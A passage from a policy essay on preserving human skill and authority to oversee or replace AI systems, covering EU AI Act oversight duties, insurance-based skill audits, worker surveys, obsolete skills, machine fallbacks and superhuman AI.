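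Regular unaided work, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, is harder to fake if it produces something useful. A hospital could have doctors read a random tenth of scans before seeing the AI's answer. This would give the doctors practice and the hospital a continuous series of unaided results, though each of these scans would take somewhat longer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law as amended by July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and stop it with a button or similar control.

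The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. One could argue that an overseer who cannot do the task unaided lacks the necessary competence, but neither Article 26 nor Article 14 says so. Nor does either require a test of unaided skill, when the overseer starts or later. Article 14 requires the system to come to a halt in a safe state, so the port could switch it off but might not have the planners it would then need.

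For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 comes closer to requiring retained skill. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must each verify it separately. The rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, and it sets no standard for how well the two people must recognise faces.

As of December 2026, these duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the law, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same dates for the duties of organisations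 that use the systems.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The unfinished standards could still define competence in a way that examiners could test. Researchers have already begun studying the wider problem of checking compliance, for example in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

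A test of skill might also be easier to enforce than the current duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, because an inspector can count how many planted errors an overseer finds but can hardly observe awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, discuss how hard the current duty is to enforce. They also argue that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

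The logs that organisations must keep could help, because some may record how often people override the system. However, organisations need to keep them for only six months, which is too short to reveal a decline over several years. Fewer overrides could also mean that the AI had improved.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, calls for rules requiring overseers to show that they can override the system, and for regular practice without it. Both measures would strengthen the law. The article also asserts that in many cases people could no longer do the job without AI, but gives no test results to support this.

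### Insurers as examiners

Insurers could have a financial reason to test skills that regulators leave untested. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) considers a client choosing between professional firms whose AI-written reports all look equally good. The client wants to know which firm's staff could still catch the AI's mistakes. A firm can signal that its staff could do so by promising to pay damages if a mistake gets through. The promise costs a skilled firm less because it expects to pay less often, so a firm with weak staff will not want to match it.

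The client will only believe a promise that the firm could afford to keep. Insurance seems to solve this, but an insurer that knows nothing about the two firms' skills will charge both the same premium. The insured part of the promise then costs them the same and tells the client nothing. In Bauer's model, the amount of money that helps clients distinguish between the firms is at most

*W* + (1 + λ)*qK*

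where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's, λ is the insurer's markup, and *q* is the probability that the insurer's audit reveals the firm's true skill. Suppose a firm has €1 million, its insurer has €5 million, and the markup is 20 percent. Without an audit, only the firm's own €1 million counts, and the result would be the same if the insurer had €500 million. If the audit has a 50 percent chance of revealing the firm's skill, the figure rises to €4 million.

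Bauer's result is theoretical and depends on audits that measure skill. Bauer's audits would examine training logs, staffing rosters and drills for handling exceptions. Logs and rosters mostly record exposure to the work, as landing counts do for pilots, so the drills would be the most informative part if an examiner scored them. Insurers could expand or restrict their coverage of AI. Some insurers began offering large policies for AI liability in 2025 and 2026, while general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026.

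Even good audits would cover only some of the relevant functions. To claim, a client has to prove that an unnoticed AI error caused the damage, and an insurer has no reason to charge for harm that nobody can claim for, such as a public gradually losing the ability to understand its own laws. Insurers may also keep their findings private. In Bauer's model, too much disclosure makes the firm's promise redundant because clients can learn about its skill from the audit, but a government trying to track national capacity would benefit from that disclosure.

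### What people say in surveys

Most current data on AI and skills at work consists of opinions. HR Reporter's *Is AI eroding workers' skills?* describes a survey by GoTo, a workplace software company, in which 30 percent of employees felt they could not function without AI and 39 percent thought dependence on it was eroding their skills. Respondents sounded more confident in Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), where 86 percent of AI users said they treated AI output as a starting point and remained responsible for the thinking.

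These results do not necessarily conflict, since someone can take responsibility for work that they could not do alone. Both companies sell AI products, and neither survey tested anyone's skills. Earlier studies of pilots and students suggest that people judge their own unaided skill poorly. Still, a group in which many people feel helpless without AI would be sensible to test first.

Clinicians have similar worries. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, says in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". This discomfort may reflect lost skill, or just the loss of a convenience. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are already introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills. Hospitals could test doctors without AI before and after adding these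 safeguards to find out whether they work.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, told Tanner about an earlier fear of lost skill that had proved mostly unnecessary. Chehade had worried that younger surgeons, who were learning to operate through small incisions or with robots, would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

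Preserving old skills also uses up limited training time. An hour that a surgeon spends practising a rarely used operation can't be spent on the one that most patients need. A government that insisted on a ratio of at least 1 for every skill people have ever had would make its services worse. Chehade's example shows why the required capacity has to change with technology. If fewer complications need open surgery, fewer surgeons have to be good at it, and the ratio rises for a legitimate reason.

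But Chehade's account is one surgeon's recollection, and it covers many complications but not all. Someone still has to operate on the remaining patients, and younger surgeons may have lost the old skill years before the new techniques could replace it. Before dropping a skill from the list, a hospital should check how often patients still need it and what happens to them. The US Navy dropped celestial navigation too early and had to bring it back.

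The comparison with AI is also imperfect because the younger surgeons replaced one human skill with another and could still operate. If AI takes over the whole task, people may lose the old skill without gaining a new one that would let them step in.

### Other machines as the fallback

A second AI system may be a much better fallback than people. It can take over within seconds, its skills do not fade without practice, and nobody has to pay thousands of experts to practise work they will probably never do. This is often the best solution for an ordinary outage, and an indicator that left it out would exaggerate the danger. Some services can also stop for a while. Film recommendation does not need a human reserve, and a port might be able to close for a day but not for a month.

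The indicator should therefore have two columns, one for the capacity available from any source and one for what people could do without AI. The first shows whether the service would survive an interruption. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a fallback has to be independent enough of the failure it addresses, so the main system and its fallback should not share a model, a data centre or a security flaw.

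The human column matters more for control. If the port replaces one AI planner with another, its ships keep moving, but its staff may be no better able to tell whether the new planner treats shipping companies fairly. If the two systems disagree, someone has to decide which to trust. A few experts may be enough for that, so supervising a service can require much less human capacity than running it by hand.

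### AI that exceeds every expert

Practice will not help if an AI system's work is beyond the ability of any human expert. Suppose an AI wrote a mathematical proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work just to read it.

Nobody would need to be able to check such a proof by hand, and preserving that ability would be pointless. Mathematicians would only have to confirm that the formal statement matched the theorem and that the checking software was sound, which are much smaller tasks.

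Most critical functions have no equivalent of Lean, which can verify that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. No program can certify that a treatment is right for a patient or that a tax law is fair. If AI surpasses every expert at such work and no other check exists, people cannot reliably judge its advice, and training will not raise the ratio to 1. This objection is correct, and it limits what preserving skills can achieve. An accurate indicator would mark the function as having no adequate human check. The government would then have to limit what the AI may do, find an independent way to verify its results, or accept the risk openly.

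Running a service without AI is often less demanding than judging the AI's best work. If a hospital loses a diagnostic system that outperforms all its doctors, the doctors only have to treat patients to an acceptable standard until it returns, perhaps the standard the hospital met before it had the system. Human fallback can therefore still be useful when AI is superhuman, although the public may become less willing to accept the older standard as it gets used to the better one.

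### Ability without authority

People who could take over may not be allowed to, or may decide not to. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say this requires the ability to set and change goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and enough agreement between the goals of the system's parts. An unaided test measures some of the capacity and part of the cycle. It does not show whether a skilled controller on a night shift is allowed to shut down the system, or whether a manager with that authority would risk the blame for a costly false alarm.

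An exercise could test this by putting staff in a situation where they should switch off the AI, without telling them so in advance. Observers would record how long the staff took to notice the problem, who made the decision, and whether the service continued afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding careful scrutiny and having an AI's output approved only by people who don't benefit from approving it. Repeating the exercise after such changes would show whether they made staff more willing to intervene.

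Chin and colleagues also stress that one group can keep control while another loses it. A country could score above 1 on every function even if most of the people able to run those functions worked for the company that supplied the AI.
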